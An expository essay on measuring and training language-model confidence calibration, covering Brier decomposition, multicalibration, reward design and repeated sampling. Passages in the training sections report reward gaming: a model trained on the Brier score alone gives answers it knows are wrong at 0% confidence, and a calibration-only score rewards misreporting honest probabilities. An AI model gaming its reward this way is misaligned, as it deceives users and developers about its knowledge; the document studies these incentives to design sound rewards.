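With enough answers, an analyst can estimate p at each confidence level from the share that are right. The average Brier score then splits exactly into two parts, a result that Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, credit to Sanders, to Murphy, and to DeGroot and Fienberg. For each confidence level c, let s be the share right and w the fraction of all answers at that level. Then

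average Brier score = sum of w(c − s)² + sum of w × s(1 − s).

The first sum is the calibration score, and the second is refinement. Refinement is low when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It therefore reflects discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the invented model with confidence levels of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on 100 questions, calibration is 0.0085 and refinement is 0.1885, which add up to its Brier score of 0.197.

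Suppose the developer corrected that model's confidence by replacing 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 with the share of answers at each level that were right, which were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The calibration term would fall to zero, but the Brier score would improve only to 0.1885. Foster and Hart prove that this is the lowest score possible without regrouping the answers, and that the same replacement is best under every proper scoring rule.

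Murphy also compared refinement with the score of a forecaster who states the base rate every time. Here the base rate is 0.74, so such a forecaster would score 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The model's refinement is better by only 0.0039. Most of the model's penalty comes from poor discrimination, and fixing its overconfidence would do little to help users find its errors.

This split doesn't work for a single response. In a group of one, the share right is either 1 or 0, so s(1 − s) is zero and the calibration term, (c − s)², is the whole score. The formula would count all 0.81 of the Seattle answer's penalty as miscalibration, and all 0.01 of a right answer's penalty too, which is the same as applying the outcome standard. Discrimination has no meaning for one item, since it depends on how the share right differs between groups.

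The reverse problem is confidence that is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about single answers. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write programs for 100 security-critical tasks, with 20 samples per task at each setting. One of their confidence measures gives every sample for a task the same number, the share of the 20 that passed the tests. If 14 pass, each sample gets 0.7, so a developer would know that six programs had failed but not which ones. Siddiq and colleagues note that this measure is perfectly calibrated for the task but cannot discriminate between its samples.

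### Seidenfeld on calibration as a goal

Calibration may be a poor goal if a forecaster can achieve it with so little knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022) argue that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as desired. They rely on a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows how to forecast one event after another, without understanding the subject, so that the forecasts become calibrated whatever happens.

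In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985) asked whether calibration gives any reason to prefer one forecaster to another when both are coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability. He concluded that calibration gives no such reason in the long run, and that in the short run it gives forecasters a reason to misreport what they think.

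The long-run argument builds on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which proves that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes as they come in expects to be well calibrated. Roughly, whenever such forecasters state 30%, they expect the event 30% of the time, so they expect their errors to cancel out. Two coherent forecasters might disagree about tomorrow's rain every day for years, and each would be practically certain of their own eventual calibration. The prospect of calibration therefore gives neither a reason to adopt the other's opinions. Without feedback the result is weaker, which is why Kadane and Lichtenstein needed the events to be independent.

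The short-run argument is more directly relevant to training. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives itself a 90% chance on five of them and a 50% chance on the other five, it is right about both, and the outcomes are independent. A developer scores it only on calibration, using the first sum in the formula above. The model can state its real probabilities or state 70% on everything:

| What the model states | Expected calibration score | Expected Brier score |
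|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.034 | 0.17 |
| 70% on all ten | 0.017 | 0.21 |

Stating 70% throughout halves the expected calibration penalty, because the share of correct answers varies less by chance in one group of ten than in two groups of five. But it discards what the model knew about which questions were harder. As Seidenfeld points out, the calibration score rewards a forecaster for ignoring some of the evidence and using the more predictable frequency of a larger group. The Brier score contains the same calibration term, but its refinement term gets worse when the model lumps the questions together, so the model gets a better expected score by stating its honest probabilities.

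A result going back to de Finetti also connects proper scoring rules to coherence. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some other set has a better Brier score whatever happens. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the Brier score here. The model that gives 90% to Seattle and later 90% to San Jose is a simple example of incoherence. Its two Brier scores add up to 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 whichever city is larger, while stating 50% both times would have given 0.50. Only the pair of responses is incoherent, because a single 90% for Seattle is coherent on its own.

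### How much evidence a wrong answer provides

Someone who defends the label can accept all this and still reply that outcomes are evidence. That is correct. Suppose you think the model's 90% answers about cities are right either 90% or 70% of the time, and you consider the two rates equally likely. You check one answer, and it is wrong. Wrong answers occur 10% of the time at the first rate and 30% at the second, so this result is three times as likely if the rate is 70%:

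(1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

Even odds therefore become 3 to 1 in favor of overconfidence, a probability of 75%. The remaining 25% is the probability that the confidence was right and the model was unlucky. *The calibration question*, a paper on the subjectivist view of probability, describes the same balance for a subjectivist forecaster, who can reasonably attribute a bad result to luck but must weigh that against the possibility of not having known enough.

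A right answer is much weaker evidence in the other direction, and it takes more than four of them to cancel one wrong answer. A right answer is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, times as likely if the rate is 70% as it is if the rate is 90%, so even odds become 9 to 7 in favor of 90%.

The strength of the conclusion depends on your starting odds. If nine out of ten such groups of answers are well calibrated, the odds of overconfidence start at 1:9, and one wrong answer raises them only to 1:3. In the earlier set of 1,000 answers stated at 90%, a fifth were city comparisons, and 30% of those were wrong, compared with 5% of the others. A wrong answer is six times as likely among the city comparisons, so seeing one raises the odds that it came from that group from 1:4 to 6:4. This means 60% of the responses labeled confident-and-wrong come from the overconfident group, compared with 20% of all responses. For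 the other 40%, the label is wrong about the group.

Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 24 answers. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard normal deviations for these levels are 1.96 and 0.84, and the approximate number of answers is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7))² ≈ 24.

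A developer might check 24 answers and call the model overconfident if six or more are wrong. A model with a 90% success rate would fail this test about 3% of the time, and a model with a 70% rate about 77% of the time. Typical results are also far more informative than a single error. Seven wrong answers out of 24 favor the 70% rate by about 30 to 1, and two wrong answers favor the 90% rate by about 28 to 1.

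Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. Distinguishing 90% from 85% at the same error levels takes more than 300. All these figures assume that the answers are independent and share the same success probability, so using them still requires choosing a group or sampling one question repeatedly.

One error is stronger evidence of overconfidence when the stated confidence is very high. If Kahneman and Tversky's surgeon says 99%, and you think her real success rate is either 99% or 75%, one patient's failure to recover is 25 times as likely at the lower rate. This strongly suggests overconfidence if you thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, but much less so if you had good reason to trust her. If she says 100%, a single error proves that her success rate is not 100%. A label applied to errors made at a stated confidence of 99% or above is therefore better evidence of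 overconfidence than the same label applied to errors made at 80%, provided the possible success rates are as far apart as in this example.

### Using the label as a training penalty

A developer might also use the label to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, each response gets a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Relying on single outcomes is less of a problem here because training depends on the average reward over many responses. A reward can be unfair to individual responses and still encourage the right behavior, but only if the right behavior gets a higher reward on average.

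A reward that only punishes confident errors gives the wrong incentive on average. Suppose the model loses one point for each wrong answer stated at 80% confidence or more, and every other answer scores 0. Siddiq and colleagues use the same threshold and call the share of such wrong answers the False Trust rate. A confident answer with success probability p has an expected reward of −(1 − p), while an unconfident answer always gets 0. Even when p is 0.99, a confident answer loses 0.01 points on average. The best policy is never to state 80% or more, so the penalty is improper. Siddiq and colleagues also report the signed gap, which would show that a model following this policy was underconfident.

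Rewarding confident right answers fixes the incentive. If they earn 1 point, confident errors cost k points and unconfident answers get 0, the expected reward for confidence is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k,

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the model should be confident above 50%, with k = 4 above 80%, and with k = 9 above 90%. An answer with p = 0.95 then gains 0.5 points on average from confidence when k is 9, and one with p = 0.85 loses 0.5.

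*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same trade-off for tests where a model can answer or say "I don't know". The instructions would give a threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is below 0.95, a model with p = 0.95 does best to answer, so a penalty for getting that question wrong doesn't show that it should have said "I don't know".

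Getting a model to learn the threshold is harder than writing down the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the threshold in its prompt. A common training method called GRPO samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, each wrong response gets a score of −1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The division removes the size of the penalty, which was the only thing that differed between thresholds. Groups that also contain an abstention can preserve some of the difference, but He and colleagues found few such groups.

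They removed the division and kept very large penalties from dominating the training. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, even their 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the thresholds by an average of 37 percentage points. The models did not learn to follow the reward's incentive on those questions, even though the incentive was right.

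A single threshold also can't teach a model to state accurate probabilities. With k = 9, answers stated at 91% and 99% earn the same reward, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this by averaging over all thresholds. Multiplying the reward at threshold t by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A response stated at c counts as confident at every threshold below c. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, its reward is c − c²/2 if it is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which equal the points for the answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a more general theorem by Schervish, in which proper rules for yes-or-no events correspond to different weightings of the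 thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

The reward needs to include the point for a right answer, because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. The expected Brier penalty for honest confidence is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1 but also when p is 0. A model trained on the Brier score alone can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, where they trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics and on questions about texts. With the Brier or logarithmic score as the only reward, the model's accuracy fell below 0.1% on every test set.

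*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard remedy, RLCR, which adds a reward for correctness to a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues show that the relative weight of the two matters. If the Brier penalty has a weight of 2 and a right answer earns 1, honest confidence has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose at 0% confidence. On a set of questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on the hard ones was 9.6% with this weight, compared with 21.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. With a weight of 1, the expected reward is p², which always rises with p, and accuracy on the same questions was 20.3%. A weight of 2 made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

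Developers who consider overconfidence worse than underconfidence can penalize it more heavily and still use a strictly proper rule. One such rule that Tan and colleagues tested gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the probability of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 loses 0.130 points on average compared with stating 0.7, while stating 0.5 loses 0.047. Models trained with rules that penalize overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident than those trained with rules that penalize underconfidence more. On one of the mathematics sets, however, the rule above reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

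## Choose the group of answers to judge against

Since one outcome reveals so little about one response, developers usually judge a response by the results of similar ones. The difficulty is deciding which ones count as similar. Suppose a model answers a question about the dose of a medicine and states 90% confidence. Its developer has checked 10,000 earlier answers at the same confidence, with these invented results:

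| Group | Answers at 90% | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10,000 | 8,900 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Medical answers | 1,000 | 720 | 0.72 | +0.18 |
| Dosage questions | 200 | 186 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

The 90% is almost exactly right when judged against all the answers, far too high against medical answers, and slightly too low against dosage questions. Chance could not explain the medical gap, but it could explain the dosage gap, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would get at least 186 out of 200 right about one time in ten.

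A narrower group uses more information about the question, but it may contain too few answers to estimate the success rate precisely. Suppose the dosage question is also about a child, and the model got 90 of 150 questions about children right, including 9 of the 12 that also concerned doses. The estimated success probability is 0.93 from the dosage group and 0.60 from the children group, and neither group contains the other. The 12 answers in both groups are the closest match, but 9 out of 12 is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

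A single case belongs to many groups, the groups suggest different probabilities, and the figures don't show which group is the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Gigerenzer complained that people leave the reference class unstated, but stating it doesn't justify the choice. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and applies it to the calibration of risk scores, such as the estimated chance that a person will commit a crime. Many writers on fairness hold that if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for people in all of those groups. Hu replies that each person also belongs to many other groups, and the scores will be miscalibrated within some of those. Saying that the score is right "on average" doesn't help, because someone still has to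 justify using the average for that group and not another.

A developer also can't demand calibration within every group. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could meet that demand, because the errors of any imperfect one form a group of their own. In the example, the 1,100 wrong answers given at 90% confidence form such a group, with 0% right. The confident-and-wrong label marks exactly this group, so demanding calibration in every possible group amounts to using the outcome standard.

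The groups must therefore be identifiable without knowing the outcomes. Even then, a developer who searches many groups will find some that look overconfident by chance. If a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 separate groups and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A gap found this way needs to be checked on new answers.

### From overall to individual calibration

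Researchers have defined calibration at several levels of detail. In the formulas below, c is the stated confidence, v is any value it can take, Y is the outcome, G is a group, and x is everything the forecaster can observe about one case.

| Type | Requirement | When 90% is the success probability of one response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | P(Y = 1 given c = v) = v | If you know only the stated confidence |
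| Within groups | P(Y = 1 given c = v and G) = v, for each G on a short list | If you also know its group, such as its topic |
| Multicalibration | The same, for each G in a large collection of overlapping groups | If you also know that it belongs to any one of those groups |
| Individual | P(Y = 1 given x) = c(x), for every x | If you know everything in x |

The two middle rows are forms of local calibration, which means calibration within smaller groups of answers.

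Overall calibration guarantees very little about one forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters can give the same day different chances of rain, one 60% and the other 30%. The first might give 60% to that day and nine others, and six of those ten days turn out wet. The second might give 30% to that day and nine different ones, and three of those ten turn out wet. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a language model's confidence scores could likewise be perfectly calibrated overall but too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of American states.

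Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to correct such errors in many groups at once. Because the groups overlap, correcting one can create errors in another, so the correction has to proceed in steps. In the basic method that Detommaso and colleagues describe, a program finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, measured as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. It shifts the confidence of those answers by that gap and repeats until every error is below a chosen tolerance.

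In the medical example, the program would first lower the confidence of all 1,000 medical answers from 90% to 72%. The 200 dosage answers would then be 21 points too low, so it would raise their confidence to 93%. Of the other 800 medical answers, 534 are right, so their confidence would now be about 5 points too high, and a third step would lower it to 67%. This assumes that no other answers share those confidence levels. The confidence for the dosage question would have gone from 90% to 72% to 93%. Each step also improves the average Brier score.

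Finding suitable groups is harder for text than for medical records, which already list a patient's age and sex. Detommaso and colleagues group prompts by clustering similar ones and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A developer could also define groups from the model's activations.

Multicalibration allows larger calibration gaps in small groups than in large ones. Detommaso and colleagues require the average squared gap within a group to be less than a tolerance, α, divided by the group's share of all answers. If α is 0.001, a group with 10% of the answers can have a typical gap of up to 0.10, and a group with 1% can have one of up to 0.32. The limit is deliberately looser for small groups because they contain too few answers to measure the gap precisely.

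The guarantee also doesn't cover the overlap between two groups unless the collection lists it separately. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 200 dosage questions and on 200 questions about children, with 50 questions in both groups. If it gets 30 of those 50 right and makes no other errors, it gets 180 out of 200 right in each group. The model is perfectly calibrated on both groups, but its 90% answers about children's doses are right only 60% of the time.

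### Why data cannot verify individual calibration

Detommaso and colleagues point out that individual calibration, which seems to be what a label for one response needs, may not be a coherent idea for a finished answer. Once x includes both the question and the answer, the answer may be either right or wrong. Its probability is then 1 or 0, and individual calibration again becomes the outcome standard. The probability can lie in between if x is only the question, since a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one occasion and wrong on another.

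Even then, a test set with one answer per question can't show whether the confidence was right. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove this for deterministic forecasters, which always give the same forecast for the same input. If such a forecaster sometimes passes a test of individual calibration on data with no repeated inputs, there is another possible world in which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated for individual inputs and passes at least as often. No training method can therefore guarantee that such a forecaster is individually calibrated, because that guarantee would itself serve as a test.

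Their proof concerns quantities on a continuous scale, but the reason is easier to see with right and wrong answers. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. In one case, it has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so it is individually calibrated. In the other, each question is randomly assigned beforehand, with a 70% probability of being one the model always gets right and a 30% probability of being one it always gets wrong. The stated 70% is then wrong for every question, because the true chance is either 100% or 0%. With only one answer per question, both cases produce the same data with the same probabilities, so no test can tell them apart. The argument fails if inputs repeat, so asking the model the same question many times is a way around the limit.

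*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate each question's success probability when questions never repeat. Suppose a researcher wants a range for each probability and wants 90% of the ranges to contain the true value, without assuming anything about how success varies between questions. The ranges then have a minimum average width that no amount of data can reduce. This minimum is 0.5 if every true probability is 0.9, and rises to 0.9, nearly the whole scale, if every true probability is 0.5.

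The ranges have to be wide because they must work for every mix of success probabilities that could have produced the data. A narrow range around 0.9 is correct if every question has a success probability of 0.9, but it is always wrong if 90% of the questions are certain successes and the rest are certain failures. A range from 0.9 to 1 would be good enough in both cases, but it would fail half the time if half the questions had a probability of 0.8 and half had a probability of 1.

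Researchers can get narrower ranges by making assumptions, for example that similar questions have similar success probabilities. But then they have to decide which questions are similar, which is the reference class problem again.

### Randomized forecasts and bets

Zhao and colleagues found a partial solution by letting the forecaster randomize its predictions. They predict quantities such as a neighborhood's crime rate, where calibration requires, among other things, that the true value fall below the predicted median half the time. A forecaster that always gives the same median for a neighborhood may always be too high there. One that varies its median at random can be too high half the time in every neighborhood. Tossing a coin between an absurdly low figure and an absurdly high one would achieve this but produce useless predictions, so Zhao and colleagues also train their forecasters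 to keep predictions close to the true value.

The advantage of randomizing is that researchers can check it by rerunning the forecaster's random choice as often as they like, even though each neighborhood supplies only one outcome. In the crime data, putting more weight on individual calibration made the forecasts less precise, but it improved calibration in the worst group containing a fifth of the test cases. In a simulated bank, the randomized forecasts did worse than standard ones when customers applied at random and better when customers applied only if they expected to gain from the bank's mistakes.

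This kind of calibration is a property of the random procedure, and any single forecast can still be far off. It also doesn't extend to whether a model's answers are right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and tosses a coin to choose between stating 60% and 80% confidence. The toss doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so the model will be right 70% of the time at either figure, and both figures are miscalibrated for that question.

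*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) describes a way to protect an individual from a wrong forecast without correcting it. In its example, a medical service tells Alice that a product has a 50% chance of working for her. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain $4. She then makes a bet with the service, paying it $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it fails. She now gets $4 either way, so she can act as if the 50% were correct, although nobody has established that it is. If her real chance is 10%, the service loses $4.80 on average from this bet, but it only needs to break even over all its customers.

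### Settling disagreements between forecasters

Two forecasters can both be calibrated overall and still disagree about the same case. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove that forecasters who accept the same data can resolve nearly all such disagreements. Suppose two monitors estimate the chance that each answer is right. On a group of 1,000 answers, the first gives 90% and the second gives 60%, but 700 of the answers are right, so both estimates are wrong for this group. Lowering the first by 20 percentage points and raising the second by 10 brings both to 70% and improves their Brier scores on these answers by 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

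The general procedure takes the cases where the two estimates differ by more than a chosen amount, ε, and splits them by which estimate is higher. It then compares each forecaster's average estimate with the outcomes in each set. If the disagreements make up a fraction α of all cases, correcting one forecaster's estimates in one of the sets will lower that forecaster's overall Brier score by at least αε²/8. Brier scores cannot fall below zero, so the procedure can repeat only a limited number of times, and it stops only when the forecasters agree to within ε on almost every case. The procedure works however detailed the description of each case is.

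The two monitors can agree and still be wrong. If half of the 1,000 answers had a success probability of 1 and the other half 0.4, the monitors would still agree on 0.7. A third monitor that could distinguish the halves would show that both estimates were wrong.

Reconciliation can also leave a few disagreements. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They can't say what his probability is, but because such people are rare, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, a developer whose two monitors disagree about a few responses could send those to human reviewers or leave them out of the training data.

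### Whether individual probabilities exist

Writers on probability disagree about whether a single case has a probability of its own. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which treat it as a property of groups, and "individualist" ones, which apply it directly to single cases. One example in the paper is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated that a faulty gene gave her an 87% risk of breast cancer. Jolie added that the risk is different for each woman. Groupists can explain a figure like 87% as the rate of cancer in a group, but they must also justify choosing that group for Jolie.

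Dawid finds no entirely satisfactory way to get from groups to individuals, so he also tries starting with probabilities for individuals. Requiring these to be calibrated in many subsets of cases leads to essentially unique values, but they depend on the information used, and usually nobody can compute them. Roth and colleagues add that the values are unique only in the limit of infinite data, and that two forecasters who meet the requirement may disagree substantially on any finite set of data. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic" philosophically but can still be useful in practice.

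Computer scientists have proposed a test that avoids the question of existence. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether an auditor could tell real outcomes from simulated ones. To simulate an outcome for an answer stated at 90%, a program draws "right" with probability 0.9 and "wrong" with probability 0.1. The auditor sees either real or simulated outcomes and replies "real" or "simulated". The forecasts pass if, for every auditor in a chosen class,

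|P("real" given real outcomes) − P("real" given simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε.

An auditor who saw only the 10,000 outcomes in the earlier example would find 11% of the real answers wrong and about 10% of the simulated ones, a small difference. An auditor who also saw the topics could easily tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones, because 28% of the real medical answers are wrong, compared with about 10% in the simulation. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing this test, with auditors who see each case and its forecast, is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The groups correspond to the distinctions the auditors can draw.

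Dwork and colleagues test forecasts against what a given auditor could have known, without assuming that the world is random. Even if every outcome is certain in advance, a forecast of 50% for each case is the best anyone can do when half the cases are successes and no feasible computation can separate them from the failures. The test still compares averages over many cases, so it can't identify a single response as overconfident.

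Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which turns selected features of a situation into a number. Even the probabilities in a casino depend on what the method leaves out. For example, in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual equal odds. On this account, an individual event has no true probability for a forecast to match, and forecasts are useful because they add up correctly. If you state 90% on each of 50 answers, the forecasts add up to 45, so they are calibrated on that set if 45 of the answers are right.

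Based on Höltgen's account, one way to choose the group is to put together answers that matter equally to you. If forecasts are calibrated within each such group, your expected gains and losses will add up to what you actually receive. Suppose you rely on 100 answers, each given with 90% confidence. Eighty are trivia, where an error costs $1, and 20 are about doses, where an error costs $50. If 10% of each kind are wrong, the errors cost $8 + $100 = $108. If all ten errors are about doses, they cost $500, although the overall calibration is the same. A developer should check calibration separately for the answers where errors cost the most.

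In *Practical foundations for probability*, Höltgen (2024) suggests that the reference class problem need not be a problem. That seems right for someone deciding how far to trust a set of answers, since their purpose determines which groups matter. But anyone who calls a particular response overconfident still needs to name the group first.

### Why the most confident answers look overconfident

The group of all answers at 90% has its own problem if stated confidence is noisy, meaning that the model might have stated a different figure for the same answer on another occasion. Suppose a model has accurate internal estimates for 900 answers, with 300 at 0.6, 300 at 0.7 and 300 at 0.8. When it states its confidence, it adds 0.1 a third of the time, subtracts 0.1 a third of the time and otherwise states the estimate unchanged.

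| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The model's average confidence and its overall share of correct answers are both 0.70, so it does not exaggerate overall. But it is overconfident by 0.10 on the answers it states at 0.9, because an answer can reach 0.9 only if the noise raised its confidence. Any method that selects the most confident answers will favor those with upward errors in confidence, as with the conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues.

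Psychologists encountered this effect when two lines of research reached opposite conclusions. Researchers who grouped judgments by objective probability found people underconfident, while those who grouped them by stated confidence found people overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people state their true judgments plus random error. The underconfidence is easiest to see at the top of the scale, where nobody can state more than 100% for an answer that is certain to be right, so errors can only lower the average stated confidence.

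In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) fitted an error model to almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory. Its predictions typically differed from the observed shares by only 0.03. They also warned, as Dorst later did, that a group with a low score can look overconfident by chance alone. In their review of studies using two-choice general-knowledge questions, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they controlled for this problem and for errors at the ends of the scale.

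Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence this way use the word for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection is fair, but both meanings matter for language models. In the example, a user who sees 90% should expect the answer to be right 80% of the time, whatever causes the gap, and the developer can correct the figures by moving each one halfway toward 70%. But the developer would be wrong to conclude from the gap that the model exaggerates.

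The confident-and-wrong label also correlates with this noise. With a threshold of 0.8, 300 of the 900 answers count as confident, and the 70 wrong ones get the label. The noise had raised the confidence of 50 of those 70 (71%), compared with 33% of all 900 answers, so the label carries information about inflated confidence. But the noise had raised the confidence of 67% of the 300 confident answers, right and wrong together. Nearly all of the label's information therefore comes from the threshold, and knowing that an answer was wrong adds very little.

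A developer can separate noise from exaggeration by asking the model for its confidence in each answer twice, selecting the 300 answers using the first figure, and averaging the second. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the average falls from 0.83 to 0.77, which is also the share of those answers that are right. If the model exaggerated, the second average would still be higher than the share that are right.

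## Estimate a success rate for one question by repeated sampling

It is useful to ask a model the same question many times, as well as to ask it twice for its confidence in one answer. People remember their first answer, so you learn little from their second. A language model can start afresh each time, so the developer can collect many answers to one question. The question success rate is the share of those answers that are right.

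### The procedure and its error

Suppose the question is again whether Seattle or San Jose has more people. The developer fixes the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The steps are then:

1. Ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly.
2. Draw k answers, each in a new conversation.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong.
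4. Divide the number right by k, and subtract the result from the stated confidence.

If the model states 90% and gives the correct answer, "San Jose", in 14 of 20 draws, the estimated success rate is 0.70 and the gap is +0.20. The draws are independent by design as long as no conversation contains an earlier answer, whereas Dorst had to assume that answers to different questions were independent.

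If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate from k draws is √(p(1 − p)/k). For p = 0.8 and 20 draws it is about 0.09, and halving it takes four times as many draws. Very small samples can be badly misleading. A model with a true rate of 0.7 answers correctly in all eight of eight draws about 6% of the time, since 0.7⁸ = 0.058.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in that case. Eight out of eight gives an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, compared methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval contained the true rate about as often as they should at the small sizes. The Wilson interval includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error is calculated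 from that rate instead of from the observed share. For eight out of eight it runs from 68% to 100%, and for 14 out of 20 from 48% to 85%.

The second interval excludes 90%, so the developer can label the model overconfident on the Seattle question. With 20 draws and a stated confidence of 90%, the interval excludes 90% whenever 15 or fewer answers are right:

| True success rate | Chance of 15 or fewer right out of 20 |
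|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 76% |

If 16 or more of the 20 answers are right, the gap is within the error and the question should stay undecided. Labeling it "not overconfident" would be a mistake, because a model with a true rate of 0.8 gets 16 or more right more than half the time. Twenty draws also can't show that 90% was too low, since a model with a true rate of 0.9 gets all 20 right about 12% of the time.

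More draws can settle some of the undecided cases. If 16 of 20 are right, the interval is 58% to 92%. If the share is still 0.80 after 100 draws, the interval is 71% to 87%, which excludes 90%. The developer should choose the number of draws in advance, because checking after every few draws and stopping at the first significant gap produces extra false alarms. False alarms also accumulate across many questions, as they do in tests on many groups. If a model states 90% on 10,000 questions and has a true rate of 0.9 on all of them, about 430 will get the label by chance. Retesting the labeled questions with fresh draws would remove most of these false alarms.

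Sampling more answers does not correct errors in marking. If the marker misjudges 7% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, a true success rate of 0.90 will look like 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.844.

### Using the share itself as the target

A developer training a monitor can also skip the yes-or-no label and use the share. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, did this for medical diagnosis and for questions about Wikipedia articles. They showed a model a question with some of the relevant evidence, drew ten answers, and trained the model's confidence c to match the share right, s. The confidence was the probability the model gave to answering now instead of asking for more information. The training penalty was the logarithmic score, with s in place of the outcome:

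−s ln c − (1 − s) ln(1 − c).

For any given c, the penalty is linear in s, so chance errors in s cancel on average and the expected penalty is still lowest when c equals the true rate. Ten draws therefore give the right target on average, even though each share is imprecise. One draw would too, but with ten times the variance. Across four models and three datasets, the training lowered the squared error between confidence and the share of correct answers by 20% to 60%.

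In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) define a standard for single questions called question-conditioned calibration. Before answering, the model states a probability q that it will be correct. The developer then samples N answers and uses a proper scoring rule to compare q with the fraction that are correct. They treat this as a test of self-description because the model is predicting its own behavior, though grading the answers still requires an outside source of truth.

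With the Brier score as the rule, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

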